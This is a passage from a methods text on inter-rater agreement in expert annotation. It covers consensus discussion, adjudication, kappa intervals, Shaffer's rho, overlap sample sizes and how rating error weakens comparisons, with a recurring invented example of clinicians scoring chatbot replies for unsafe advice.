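Agreement can also rise because an organization demands it. Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, considers tests in which two judges rate each piece of work and a third judge adds a rating whenever they differ by more than one point. The third rating replaces whichever of the first two is further from it, and judges whose ratings differ too often from the others' face retraining or dismissal. Judges therefore have a reason to give the rating they expect other judges to give.

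To show where this leads, Linacre made up ratings of seven pieces of work by ten judges on a scale from 1 to 6, so that no two judges ever differ by more than one point on the same piece. The ten rows contain only four different patterns:

| Judges with this pattern | Work 1 | Work 2 | Work 3 | Work 4 | Work 5 | Work 6 | Work 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
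| Four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Linacre analysed ratings of this kind with a Rasch model, which places works and judges on one scale of log-odds units, or logits. The scale was about 40 logits long. A difference of 5 logits corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1, so a 40-logit scale implies that the judges hardly ever wavered and behaved more like machines than like people forming their own opinions.

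Linacre argues that each rating should supply independent information about the work. Two judges who always gave identical ratings would amount to one judge, however impressive their agreement. Some arithmetic shows how much information can disappear. If *n* raters each have a typical error of one point, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, then

typical error of the average = √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

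If each rater's typical error is 1 point and the errors are unrelated, averaging two scores reduces the error to 0.71 points and averaging ten reduces it to 0.32. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the raters share misreadings or copy one another, averaging two scores reduces the error only to 0.95 points and averaging ten only to 0.91. The average of ten such raters is about as accurate as that of 1.2 independent ones, even though the ten agree with each other more than independent raters would.

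Linacre's matrix does not show that real judges behave this way. Judges who all understood the scale perfectly would also produce closely matching ratings, and nobody could tell from the ratings alone which had happened. Linacre writes about replacement scores and pressure from retraining, not discussion, but the argument also applies to a study in which a lead researcher goes through a coder's disagreements every week. The coder can learn which answers avoid a conversation, much as observers in behavioural research have adopted their checker's version of a code.

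### Whether discussion makes scores more accurate

If discussion mostly corrects mistakes, agreed scores should be closer to an expert standard than a plain average of the separate scores. Johnson and colleagues tested this on student writing in 2005, with an expert committee's scores as the standard. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) reports that the agreed scores correlated with the committee's scores about as well as the averages did on overall quality, style, conventions and sentence formation. On content and organization, the agreed scores correlated slightly better, but not significantly so.

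On that evidence, discussion between raters does no harm and may help a little, but averaging their ratings works almost as well and doesn't require a meeting. But yes-or-no codes can't be usefully averaged, so when two clinicians disagree about whether a reply is unsafe, they have to discuss it, ask a third person or record the disagreement.

In *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*, Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017) analysed 524 writing scores from an English placement exam. Negotiation between raters greatly reduced bias, meaning a rater's tendency to be unusually harsh or lenient on one part of the rubric or towards one test taker. It did not change the raters' overall severity. The three raters interviewed also said that negotiating had helped them understand the rubric.

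Discussion only partly prepares a clinician to rate alone. It can stop a clinician from marking down one system's chatty style, which makes comparisons between two systems fairer. But a clinician who is strict with every system will probably stay strict after the discussion, and will then score most of the texts. A bias that shrank during discussion may also grow again on texts that the raters don't discuss.

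Other studies are less favourable to discussion. Ahmadi (2019), in *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, cites a 1999 study by Clauser and colleagues in which discussion made scores only minimally more precise. Ahmadi also quotes Smolik's 2008 conclusion that discussion "does not function satisfactorily as a score resolution method", although Smolik thought it could be useful for training.

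Ahmadi tested that use with five Iranian doctoral students, who rated 15 recordings of spoken English, held three discussion sessions about 20 other recordings, and then rated the first 15 again. Exact agreement among the students and an expert rose from 63% to 75%, and the students reported scoring faster and with more confidence. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity, since the students had heard the 15 recordings before and the study had no comparison group. Discussion can also make raters overcorrect, as the strictest of the five became the second most lenient.

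Adjudication is the main alternative to discussion, and Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, had unusually good data on it. In Pennsylvania, more than 1,500 students wrote four essays each, and two separate teams of three people scored every essay. Hill could therefore calculate what would have happened under different rules for calling in a team's third reader, and use the other team to check the result:

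| | No third reader | Third reader after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra scorings | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' total scores | .85 | .85 |
| Average difference between the teams' totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Essays that one team passed and the other failed | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Sending 79% of the essays to a third reader made almost no difference, so settling every disagreement within a team can take a lot of work and still leave two teams about as far apart as before. Hill tested a third reader, not discussion, so the data cannot show whether discussion would have worked better. Using three essays per student instead of one helped more, cutting the share of conflicting pass decisions from 12–18% to 8–9%, although it also meant more scoring. When the aim is to compare two chatbots' averages, rating more replies may be a better use of expert time than settling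 every one-point difference, but it would not correct a rater who is consistently too strict.

In grant review, discussion often leaves the decision unchanged. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Those could be the proposals that most needed a second look, and the estimates don't measure whether the panels were right to move them.

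### Who gives way

Raters can converge without anyone making an argument. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in which faculty at US medical schools scored submissions and then saw scores that appeared to come from other anonymous reviewers. The experimenters had chosen these scores at random to be higher or lower than the reviewer's own. 47% of reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of roughly 185 changes were towards the other scores.

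In this experiment, the scores moved closer together, but none of the extra agreement reflected the quality of the submissions. Moving towards a colleague's score is often sensible because the colleague may have noticed something, though here there was nothing to notice. A rater who can see a colleague's entries in a shared spreadsheet can be influenced in the same way, even if the two never speak.

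Raters who discuss their scores also have their reputations to think about. One of Ahmadi's five raters said that, for fear of losing face, raters sometimes changed their scores without being convinced, or reported a score closer to the others' than the one they had given. Ahmadi had told them that they did not have to reach consensus. This is one person's account, but it describes a problem that no analysis of the reported scores could detect, since even the "separate" scores were sometimes false. An easy remedy is to have raters record their scores, before anyone speaks, somewhere they cannot change them.

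It is harder to predict who will give way. Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of experienced Danish examiners. Each examiner rated 15 scripts alone, then met a partner to agree on final scores. The partners' original scores differed on 80 of the 150 scripts. They settled on the midpoint for 15 of these, and for the other 65 the final score was closer to one examiner's original. In one pair, the final score was closer to Astrid's nine times and to Helle's once. In six of the ten pairs, the examiner who spoke less got their way more often, and the most dominant talker usually conceded.

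Lindhardsen defends this kind of assessment because a score is sounder, she argues, when raters have had to justify it to someone else. The examiners agreed. In 95% of the cases where their starting scores differed, they considered the final score more accurate than their own. Their view has some support, since several mentioned catching oversights. But there was no outside standard to check it against, and, as Lindhardsen acknowledges, they made their living from the procedure. Her argument also doesn't require raters to give up their separate scores, which the Danish examiners produced before every discussion.

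Differences in rank probably make deference more likely, though there is little direct evidence. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, surgeons judged 22 hospital cases, with about 49 responses per case. The odds that a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) would identify a problem with a physician's care were 3.6 times those for a senior surgeon, while the seniors were more likely to call care controversial or inappropriate. Everyone answered anonymously, so the study cannot show how many residents would have kept quiet in an open meeting. But because junior and senior experts notice different things, a team that defers to its most senior member may lose information. Having the junior rater state a score first is a simple precaution.

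Similar problems arise when the annotators are language models. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), groups of models discussed over several rounds how to code texts. In one example, their differently worded codes about sexist stereotypes in mining media converged while keeping the original meaning. In another, a set of distinct codes collapsed into one vague label that every model adopted. Two examples can't show how common either outcome is. In a larger test, Borchers and colleagues compared 18 configurations of six models on more than 77,000 coding decisions, and single models did as well as groups that reached consensus, or better.

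### When the whole team shares a mistake

Teams usually discuss only the texts their raters disagree on, so errors the raters share go uncorrected. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts related to anxiety, suggests how common such errors can be. Two annotators labelled 1,000 posts separately and agreed on 511. The paper's first author then reviewed every post against the guidelines and proposed a final label, which a second author checked. They changed 120 of the 511 labels the annotators had agreed on, or 23.5%.

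The reviewers could also make mistakes. The second author saw the first author's proposals, which could have influenced the checking, as *Beyond the Keyword* acknowledges. Still, checking only the disagreements would have missed all 120. *When raters disagree, then what* similarly notes that a rule for resolving obvious disagreements in a spoken English test could miss other unusual ratings.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) went further by asking an outsider to judge the team's work. Three people with backgrounds in education and five language models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes, and a message could receive several. The human coders had completed three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed their results and recorded decisions about borderline cases.

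Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes both coders gave a message divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. If one coder chose "grading" and "feedback" and another chose "feedback" and "lesson planning", their similarity would be 1/3. Similarity averaged 0.52 between human coders and 0.30 between humans and models. The usual interpretation would be that the models coded worse.

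An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human-model comparisons where this expert had a clear preference, they chose the human's codes 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%. The expert's preference for the model's codes ranged from 37% of comparisons with the worst of the five models to 59% with the best.

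The results for some codes suggest that the human coders had agreed on too narrow an interpretation. For skills in English language arts, human agreement was 0.48, close to the overall average, but in disputed cases the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses of the code and only 30% of the humans'. For planning a whole lesson, the figures were 56% and 32%. The expert sided with the humans more often on other codes. For support tailored to students at different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the humans' uses and 27% of the models'.

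These results are limited because they come from teachers' messages, not machine-generated text, and rely on a single judge. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. The percentages for individual codes are also rough, since half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs.

The study also had no group of human coders who skipped calibration, so it cannot show that calibration caused the narrow interpretations. Liu and colleagues suggest inattention during a long coding job as another possible cause. The study does show that a team can measure agreement properly, on scores given separately, and still share an interpretation that an outside expert rejects. In a study of unsafe medical advice, it would be sensible to have a clinician from outside the team check a few dozen replies that both raters judged safe.

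### What to keep

Researchers who use discussion should keep each rater's separate score, the agreed score and the reason for every change. *Beyond the Keyword* shows the value of the first two. Its annotators disagreed on 489 posts, and the reviewers chose the first annotator's label for 164 of them, the second's for 245 and neither for 80, or about one in six. Nobody recorded the reasons for these decisions, so the paper can't explain them.

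In the invented health study, part of the record might look like this:

| Reply | First clinician | Second clinician | Agreed score | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Unsafe | Not unsafe | Unsafe | Second clinician overlooked the dose |
| 42 | Not unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | New ruling: advice to stop a prescribed drug is always unsafe |
| 63 | Unsafe | Not unsafe | Unsafe | Second clinician deferred; no new argument |

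Each reason calls for a different action. The overlooked dose needs nothing further unless such slips are frequent. The new ruling has to go into the rubric, and the clinicians have to recheck the replies they scored before making it. The deferral is still a disagreement, so the researchers should count it as one or send the reply to a third clinician.

The record also shows whether one person usually wins. If the two clinicians were equally likely to win each disagreement, the same one would win all six in the study only about 3% of the time. A clinician who won all six might know more about the subject, and the reasons for each decision would help show whether that was so.

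The separate scores also matter for the final analysis. Testing programmes commonly double-score 10–20% of responses, and Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* argues that resolving disagreements only within that share makes the scores there no longer comparable with the rest. In the invented study, if the first clinician scores the other 900 replies alone, the scores comparable with those are the ones the same clinician gave the 100 shared replies before the discussion.

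## How far agreement on a shared sample carries over to the rest

In the invented study, the two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.69 on the 100 replies they both scored. If one clinician scores the other 900 alone, the researchers are assuming that the two would have agreed about as closely on those.

The same figure may not show that any clinician with the rubric would score as these two did, though readers often take it that way. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, calls this wider claim external reliability and the narrower claim about the two raters internal reliability, and argues that using a coefficient only for the narrower claim risks an illusion of rigour. This seems too strict for a team that only wants to know whether one member can finish the scoring. But a larger sample of texts can't support the wider claim, because it adds no raters. Krippendorff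 warns that two raters may not be enough for that claim, and Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, recommend that at least one coder should have had no part in writing the rubric.

### The margin of error

Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because a different 100 replies would have given a different kappa. A simple formula for the standard error of kappa is

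standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of texts) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the invented study, the standard error of kappa is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) / 0.196, or about 0.12. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.46 to 0.93, which ranges from moderate to almost perfect agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

The interval is wide because kappa here depends on only six disagreements. Another random 100 replies would usually contain between two and eleven, and each disagreement moves kappa by about 0.05. At the sample's 6% rate, the clinicians would disagree on about 54 of the other 900 replies, but the true number could easily be 25 or 110. Double-scoring 400 replies instead of 100 would halve the width of the interval.

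The simple formula treats chance agreement as known, although researchers estimate it from the same sample. This makes little difference here, since the longer formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 gives 0.46 to 0.92. The symmetry of the interval is a bigger problem. If the clinicians had agreed on all 100 replies, the standard error would be zero, which would wrongly imply that they could never disagree on further replies. In *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa*, He, Baker and colleagues note that the distribution of kappa is usually lopsided and shifts with the base rate, and that statisticians have not settled on one standard error for it. An alternative is to test each possible true kappa and keep those under which the observed counts would not be surprising. A chi-squared test of this kind gives 0.42 to 0.86, so both ends of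 the simple interval are somewhat too high.

Intervals from real data are just as wide. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reanalyses a textbook example in which four coders assigned 41 codes to 12 units. The coders agreed perfectly on eight of the units, and alpha is 0.743, but the 95% interval runs from 0.459 to 1.000.

### How often a passing sample misleads

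Many researchers report no interval and only check whether kappa passes a threshold. Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues (2020) simulated this practice in *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability*. Each of the 12,000 runs generated 10,000 yes-or-no codes for each of two imaginary raters, so the true kappa was known, and then recalculated kappa on a random sample. A run counted as an error if the sample passed the threshold but the full data did not.

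When a category appeared in 5% of texts and the threshold was a kappa of 0.7, about 24% of the 80-text samples that passed came from data whose true kappa was below 0.7. The share was about 15% with 200 texts and 6% with 800. Of the sizes tested, only samples of 2,000 or more had a share below 5%. Other common measures of agreement had the same problem.

An earlier simulation shows how much the base rate matters. Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *Can We Rely on IRR?*, used a threshold of 0.65 and found these shares of misleading passes:

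| Base rate | 80 texts | 200 texts | 400 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 20% | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 80 texts contains about one example of the category. Kappa is 1 if both raters flag only that text, and 0 if only one of them does. The invented study, with a base rate of 11% and 100 replies, is closest to the 10% row. A smaller collection didn't help much either, because with only 1,000 items in the full data, the share fell below 5% only if the raters double-scored at least 400 of them and the category applied to at least 20%.

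These percentages depend on how many bad data sets went into the simulation, so they don't give the chance that a particular study has been misled. Eagan and colleagues drew true kappas at random from 0.30 to 1.00, so more than half of the simulated pairs of raters would have had a true kappa below 0.7. Suppose that a sample passes 20% of the time when the true kappa is 0.6 and 80% of the time when it is 0.8. If half of all teams are at 0.6, then 20% of passes are misleading. If only a tenth of teams are at 0.6, the share is about 3%, and if nine-tenths are, it is 69%. A team that has calibrated carefully is less likely to be misled than the simulation implies, though it can seldom show how much less likely.

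### Shaffer's rho

Eagan and colleagues recommend a test called Shaffer's rho, after their co-author David Williamson Shaffer, which asks whether raters with unacceptable agreement could have produced the observed kappa by luck. Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rho for Inter Rater Reliability*, the manual for their software, describe the steps:

1. The researchers choose the lowest true kappa they would accept, and calculate kappa on their overlap sample.
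2. The software generates 800 complete sets of codes from two imaginary raters. Each set has about the same base rate as the real data, but a true kappa below the chosen threshold.
3. It draws a sample from each set, of the same size and by the same method as the real overlap sample.
4. It calculates kappa on each of these 800 samples.
5. Rho is the share of the 800 kappas that equal or exceed the real one. If rho is below 0.05, the researchers conclude that agreement on the full collection would have passed the threshold.

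In a rough calculation for the invented study, rho is between 0.1 and 0.2 at a threshold of 0.65. A kappa of 0.69 on 100 replies therefore doesn't establish that the true kappa is above 0.65.

Rho also depends on which imaginary raters it includes. By default, the true kappas in step 2 range from 0.40 up to the threshold. Raters at 0.40 seldom pass by luck and bring the average down, so raters just below the threshold will pass more than 5% of the time. The default threshold is 0.9, so testing a lower standard requires changing it. The software can also find the smallest sample on which rho could fall below 0.05. A smaller sample would fail even if the two experts agreed perfectly, so it helps to check the size before they start rating.

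### Whether a near miss should count

He and colleagues object that Eagan and colleagues count a true kappa of 0.69 behind a sample kappa of 0.71 as an error, exactly as they would a true kappa of 0.30. Thresholds are conventions, so it is hard to see why a shortfall of 0.01 should matter. He and colleagues instead fixed the true kappa and drew 100,000 samples to see how often they would pass. With a threshold of 0.7, the results were:

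| True kappa | 80 texts | 100 texts | 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 1.3% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

If a pair of raters passes on 200 texts, their true kappa is very unlikely to be 0.5 and fairly unlikely to be 0.6. Researchers who need to be strict can also raise the passing threshold. If they want a true kappa above 0.65 and require 0.75 on 200 texts, a pair whose true kappa is exactly 0.65 will pass only 2.4% of the time.

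The two sets of results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Eagan et al. asked how many of the samples that passed should have failed, while He et al. asked how many samples from raters of known quality would pass. The reply obscures this difference by describing the earlier error rate as a share of all 12,000 runs, when Eagan et al. divided by the passing samples only.

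He and colleagues are persuasive about near misses, but less so when they propose tolerating errors 20% of the time. They justify this by analogy with planning experiments, where 20% is the accepted risk of missing a real effect. Accepting unreliable scores is closer to reporting an effect that doesn't exist, for which the usual limit is 5%. They add that readers can reject this proposal and still use their tables.

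The tables are also too optimistic for rare categories. The simulation randomly chose whether raters marked a code as present or absent, so each category applied to about half the texts. For a category in 5% of texts, raters with a true kappa of 0.6 would pass a threshold of 0.7 on about 22% of samples of 200, instead of 3%. Most faults that experts look for in machine-generated text, including unsafe advice and fabricated sources, usually occur at rates much closer to 5% than to 50%.

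### Testing until a sample passes

Both simulations assume a single test, but raters often take several. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* advises researchers to measure agreement, study the disagreements, refine the procedure and repeat until agreement is adequate. This works well for improving a rubric, but it makes the last kappa a poor estimate of true agreement. Raters with a true kappa of 0.6 have a 9% chance of passing a 0.7 threshold on one sample of 100 (see the table above), and a 38% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. For the category that appears in 5% of texts, the chance of passing at least once in five samples of 200 is about 71%.

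These figures assume that the raters learn nothing between attempts. Most will learn something, but researchers should still report the number of attempts. If the rubric and training stayed the same between two attempts, the fairest estimate combines the texts from both, including those from failed attempts.

### Pooling categories or systems

Researchers sometimes calculate one agreement coefficient across a whole rubric, which can make chance agreement look like real agreement. Suppose that one code, "recommends seeing a doctor", applies to 90% of replies and another, "unsafe", applies to 10%. Two raters who know these rates and assign each code at random to match them will agree on 82% of replies for each code, with a kappa of zero. If researchers pool all the yes-or-no decisions, half of them are "yes" and chance agreement falls to 50%. The same 82% then gives a kappa of 0.64, although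 the raters have agreed only that one code is common and the other rare.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) compares human experts with a language model on 14 items in three categories (reasoning, retrieval and generation) and calculates alpha for each category as well as overall. It explains that the overall figure is not an average of the three because expected disagreement depends on how common each code is. Lacy and colleagues recommend checking every variable separately. A weaker rule from Miles and colleagues, cited by Halpin, requires agreement of 0.8 on 95% of the codes. A rubric with 20 codes could meet that rule with agreement below 0.8 on one code, which could be the code for dangerous advice.

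Pooling systems hides a different problem. If the 100 shared replies in the invented study included 50 from each chatbot, the counts could be:

| | Both unsafe | Split | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 7 | 0 | 43 | 1.00 |
| Second chatbot | 1 | 6 | 43 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 8 | 6 | 86 | 0.69 |

The second chatbot might hedge its advice in a way the rubric does not cover. A clinician working alone would then settle all those cases by personal habit, and the comparison between the chatbots would partly measure that habit. Fifty replies are too few to be sure, since a rough interval for the kappa of 0.18 runs from below zero to about 0.8. A study that compares systems needs an overlap sample large enough to check agreement on each system.

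### A sample unlike the remaining texts

All of these calculations assume that the overlap sample is drawn at random from the texts in question. Lacy and colleagues therefore want a probability sample of the actual study material, and Krippendorff adds that it must be large enough to represent the material's diversity. Samples chosen for convenience are often unrepresentative. If the first 100 replies all concern colds and headaches, the clinicians' agreement on them is weak evidence that they would agree on replies about drug interactions. If the developers release a new version of the chatbot halfway through, its replies may be longer or fail in new ways. Even a perfect random sample cannot show whether the rater's judgments change after the sample is finished.

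Studies of language models often collect several replies to each question, which makes a sample less informative than the same number of unrelated replies. Suppose a sample has 100 replies, five to each of 20 questions. Clinicians who disagree about one reply to a question on stopping antidepressants will probably disagree about the other four. If disagreements on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 replies carry about as much information as 45 unrelated ones. Sampling one reply to each of 100 different questions would avoid this loss.

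### Rare categories

When raw agreement is high but alpha is low, Lacy and colleagues suggest replacing alpha with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 has the same weakness as PABAK. In the invented study, a clinician who never marked a reply unsafe would still score 0.88 against the first clinician. According to Lacy and colleagues, Krippendorff answers that a low alpha on a rare category may mean the sample contains too few examples, and that researchers should deliberately draw more of them. Lacy and colleagues reply that rarity is sometimes the finding itself, as with the near absence of elderly people from television. That is a good reason to keep the true base rate in the results, but raters can still practise and test themselves on a sample with more examples of the rare category.

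Drawing extra examples does require a correction. Suppose that a language model screens all 1,000 replies and flags 200 as possibly unsafe. The clinicians then score 100 of the flagged replies and 100 of the other 800:

| | Both unsafe | Split | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged replies | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| 100 other replies | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| Simple total | 37 | 18 | 145 |
| Weighted total | 80 | 60 | 860 |

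The simple total gives a kappa of 0.75 (with the splits divided equally between the clinicians), but that figure applies to a collection in which half the replies are flagged. Each flagged reply in the sample represents two replies in the real collection, and each unflagged reply represents eight. Multiplying the rows by 2 and 8 gives the weighted total, which has a kappa of 0.69.

The clinicians now have 55 replies that at least one of them marked unsafe, compared with about 28 expected in a random sample of 200. However, the weighted kappa is more sensitive to disagreements about the unflagged replies. One more disagreement among them would lower it by about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for one more among the flagged replies. Researchers still have to sample the unflagged group because it contains the unsafe replies that the screen missed.

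The simple standard error doesn't apply to such a sample. Shaffer's rho can handle one kind of oversampling, because the software can draw a minimum share of each simulated sample from texts that the first imaginary rater marked positive, as the researchers did with the real texts. That makes the test fair, but the unweighted kappa still doesn't describe agreement on the whole collection.

### How many texts to score twice

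Many studies double-score a fixed percentage of their texts, often 10% or 20%. Eagan and colleagues mention one study that used 10% of 160 messages and another that used a third of 151, neither of which justified its choice. The trouble with percentages is that precision depends almost entirely on the number of texts. If the clinicians' agreement and the 11% base rate stayed the same, a 10% sample would give very different results in collections of different sizes:

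| Collection | 10% sample | Unsafe replies per clinician | Rough margin around kappa of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 2 | ±0.53 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | ±0.24 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 110 | ±0.08 |

Lacy and colleagues advise against setting the size of the shared sample as a percentage of the collection, and want studies to report the number of texts in it. They point to two better methods for choosing that number. Lacy and Riffe's 1996 formula uses the size of the collection, the confidence level, the desired precision and a guess at the true level of agreement. Krippendorff's method uses the number of coders and categories, the lowest acceptable alpha and the significance level.

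ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* explains Krippendorff's table, which rests on a formula by Bloch and Kraemer. For two coders it is

sample size = 2z² × [(1 + α)(3 − α) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − α)) − α]

where α is the lowest acceptable alpha, p is the share of texts in the category, and z is about 1.65 for a significance level of 0.05. With four equally common codes, p is 0.25, and the formula gives 81 codings for an alpha of at least 0.667 and 139 for at least 0.800. ATLAS.ti tells users to choose a smaller p when some codes are rarer than others. It also offers a rule of thumb, that each code should be frequent enough to produce five agreements by chance. For rare categories the two rules diverge sharply:

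| Base rate | Formula, alpha at least 0.667 | Formula, alpha at least 0.800 | Five chance agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81 | 139 | 80 |
| 11% | about 160 | about 270 | about 410 |
| 5% | about 330 | about 560 | 2,000 |
| 1% | about 1,600 | about 2,700 | 50,000 |

ATLAS.ti counts "codings", which it is safer to read as texts that both raters score. The formula is a reasonable starting point, but the rule of thumb is impractical for anything rare. A study that uses the 81 or 139 for a category found in 5% of its texts has about a quarter of the sample it needs. Even with a large enough sample, the observed alpha has to be well above the minimum to pass. An alpha of 0.70 from 160 replies would leave true values well below 0.667 plausible.

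For a rare category, the simplest way to plan the overlap sample is by the number of texts that at least one rater will flag. The invented study had 14, which gave a margin of about 0.24 either way. At the same level of agreement, a category in 5% of texts would need a random sample of roughly 215 to produce 14 flagged texts and about the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many flagged texts. A category in 1% of texts would have only about ten true examples in the collection of 1,000, so no overlap sample could establish how well two clinicians agree on it. Researchers who care about such a category have to collect more texts or have both clinicians look for it in every reply.

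## The error that remains when one rater scores each text

Even if the two clinicians would agree as closely on the other 900 replies as they did on the 100 in the overlap sample, and the one who continues alone does not drift, each of those 900 replies has only one score, which includes that clinician's error. This error may hardly affect a comparison of average scores, but it can substantially distort a correlation or a published rate of unsafe advice.

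### What a second score would add

For scores on a scale, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × single-rater reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × single-rater reliability)

If the single-rater ICC is 0.60, averaging two raters gives 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75, and averaging three gives 1.80 / 2.20 = 0.82. Each further rater adds less, and raters who are already reliable gain little from company:

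| One rater | Two averaged | Three averaged | Five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a language dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar the words in each of 353 pairs were. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had 0.95. They then had new raters repeat the exercise twice and compared the two sets of averages directly. The formula's predictions, which needed only two ratings per pair, closely matched the measured reliability for averages of up to 13 ratings.

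Wong and Paritosh complain that many datasets are published with the reliability of single ratings although everybody uses the averages, which makes the data look worse than they are. When most texts have only one rater, researchers can make the opposite mistake and report the reliability of an average. If three clinicians score the overlap sample and the researchers report an ICC of 0.82 for their average, readers will think the data excellent by Cicchetti's standard, but the 900 replies with one score have a reliability of only 0.60. Readers can calculate the single-rater figure by dividing the average-rater figure by *k* − (*k* − 1) × that figure, where *k* is the number of raters averaged. Here that gives 0.82 / (3 − 1.64) = 0.60. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures where researchers use averages.

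The formula assumes that raters' errors are unrelated, so it overstates how much averaging improves accuracy when clinicians misread the rubric in the same way. No equivalent formula exists for majority votes on categories, which Wong and Paritosh list as an open problem.

### Weaker correlations, larger samples

Random error in scores weakens any correlation that researchers calculate from them. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the standard formula, which goes back to Spearman:

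observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that researchers want to know whether longer replies are better, and that the true correlation between length and quality is 0.30. A computer counts the words without error, but one clinician's quality scores have a reliability of 0.60, so the researchers should expect a correlation of about 0.30 × √0.60 = 0.23. A weaker correlation takes more texts to detect. For an 85% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, they would need:

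| Raters per reply | Reliability | Expected correlation | Replies | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.23 | 164 | 164 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.26 | 130 | 260 |
| Three | 0.82 | 0.27 | 119 | 357 |

Error-free scores would require 97 replies. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* also starts from 97 and shows that the required sample grows to 201 if both measures have a reliability of 0.7. It concludes that investing in reliable measures is more efficient than scanning many people. That is sound advice when every extra participant needs a brain scan, but machine-generated replies cost almost nothing, and the expert's time is the main expense. In the table, adding a second clinician reduces the number of replies needed by 34 but increases the number of scores by 96. *A standard for test reliability in group research* likewise rejects the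 conventional minimum of 0.70 or 0.80 for studies of groups, because a larger sample can make up for lower reliability.

Rating errors do less harm to comparisons of averages. Random errors on a rating scale tend to cancel out, so they don't bias the difference between two chatbots' average scores. But they spread the scores out, which multiplies the standardized difference (the difference divided by that spread) by the square root of the reliability. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* found in simulations that poor reliability shrinks group differences much as it shrinks correlations. With a reliability of 0.60, a study needs about 1.7 times (1 / 0.60) as many replies as it would with error-free scores.

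This calculation holds the texts constant and varies only the rater's error. An ICC can also be low because the texts deserve similar scores, and in that case it is a poor guide to the chance of detecting a difference. Suppose a clinician's errors have a variance of 1. If the replies' true scores have a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80 and the total variance is 5. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.50, but the total variance is 2, so the researchers need 60% fewer replies to detect the same half-point difference between chatbots.

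### Errors in yes-or-no codes

Errors on a yes-or-no code do not cancel in this way. A clinician may miss an unsafe reply or wrongly flag a safe one, and these two errors are equally common only by coincidence.

In the invented study, suppose that 5% of one chatbot's replies and 15% of the other's are truly unsafe. The clinician catches 80% of unsafe replies, which is the clinician's sensitivity, and clears 97% of safe ones, which is the specificity. With 500 replies from each chatbot, the expected results are:

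| | Safer chatbot | Riskier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 25 (5%) | 75 (15%) |
| Unsafe and flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Safe but flagged | 14 | 13 |
| All flagged | 34 (6.9%) | 73 (14.6%) |

A gap of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 7.7, and about four in ten of the replies flagged for the safer chatbot are in fact safe. The general formula is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

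Subtracting one chatbot's observed rate from the other's leaves

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 10 × 0.77. Rating more replies makes the estimate of 7.7 more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to 10.

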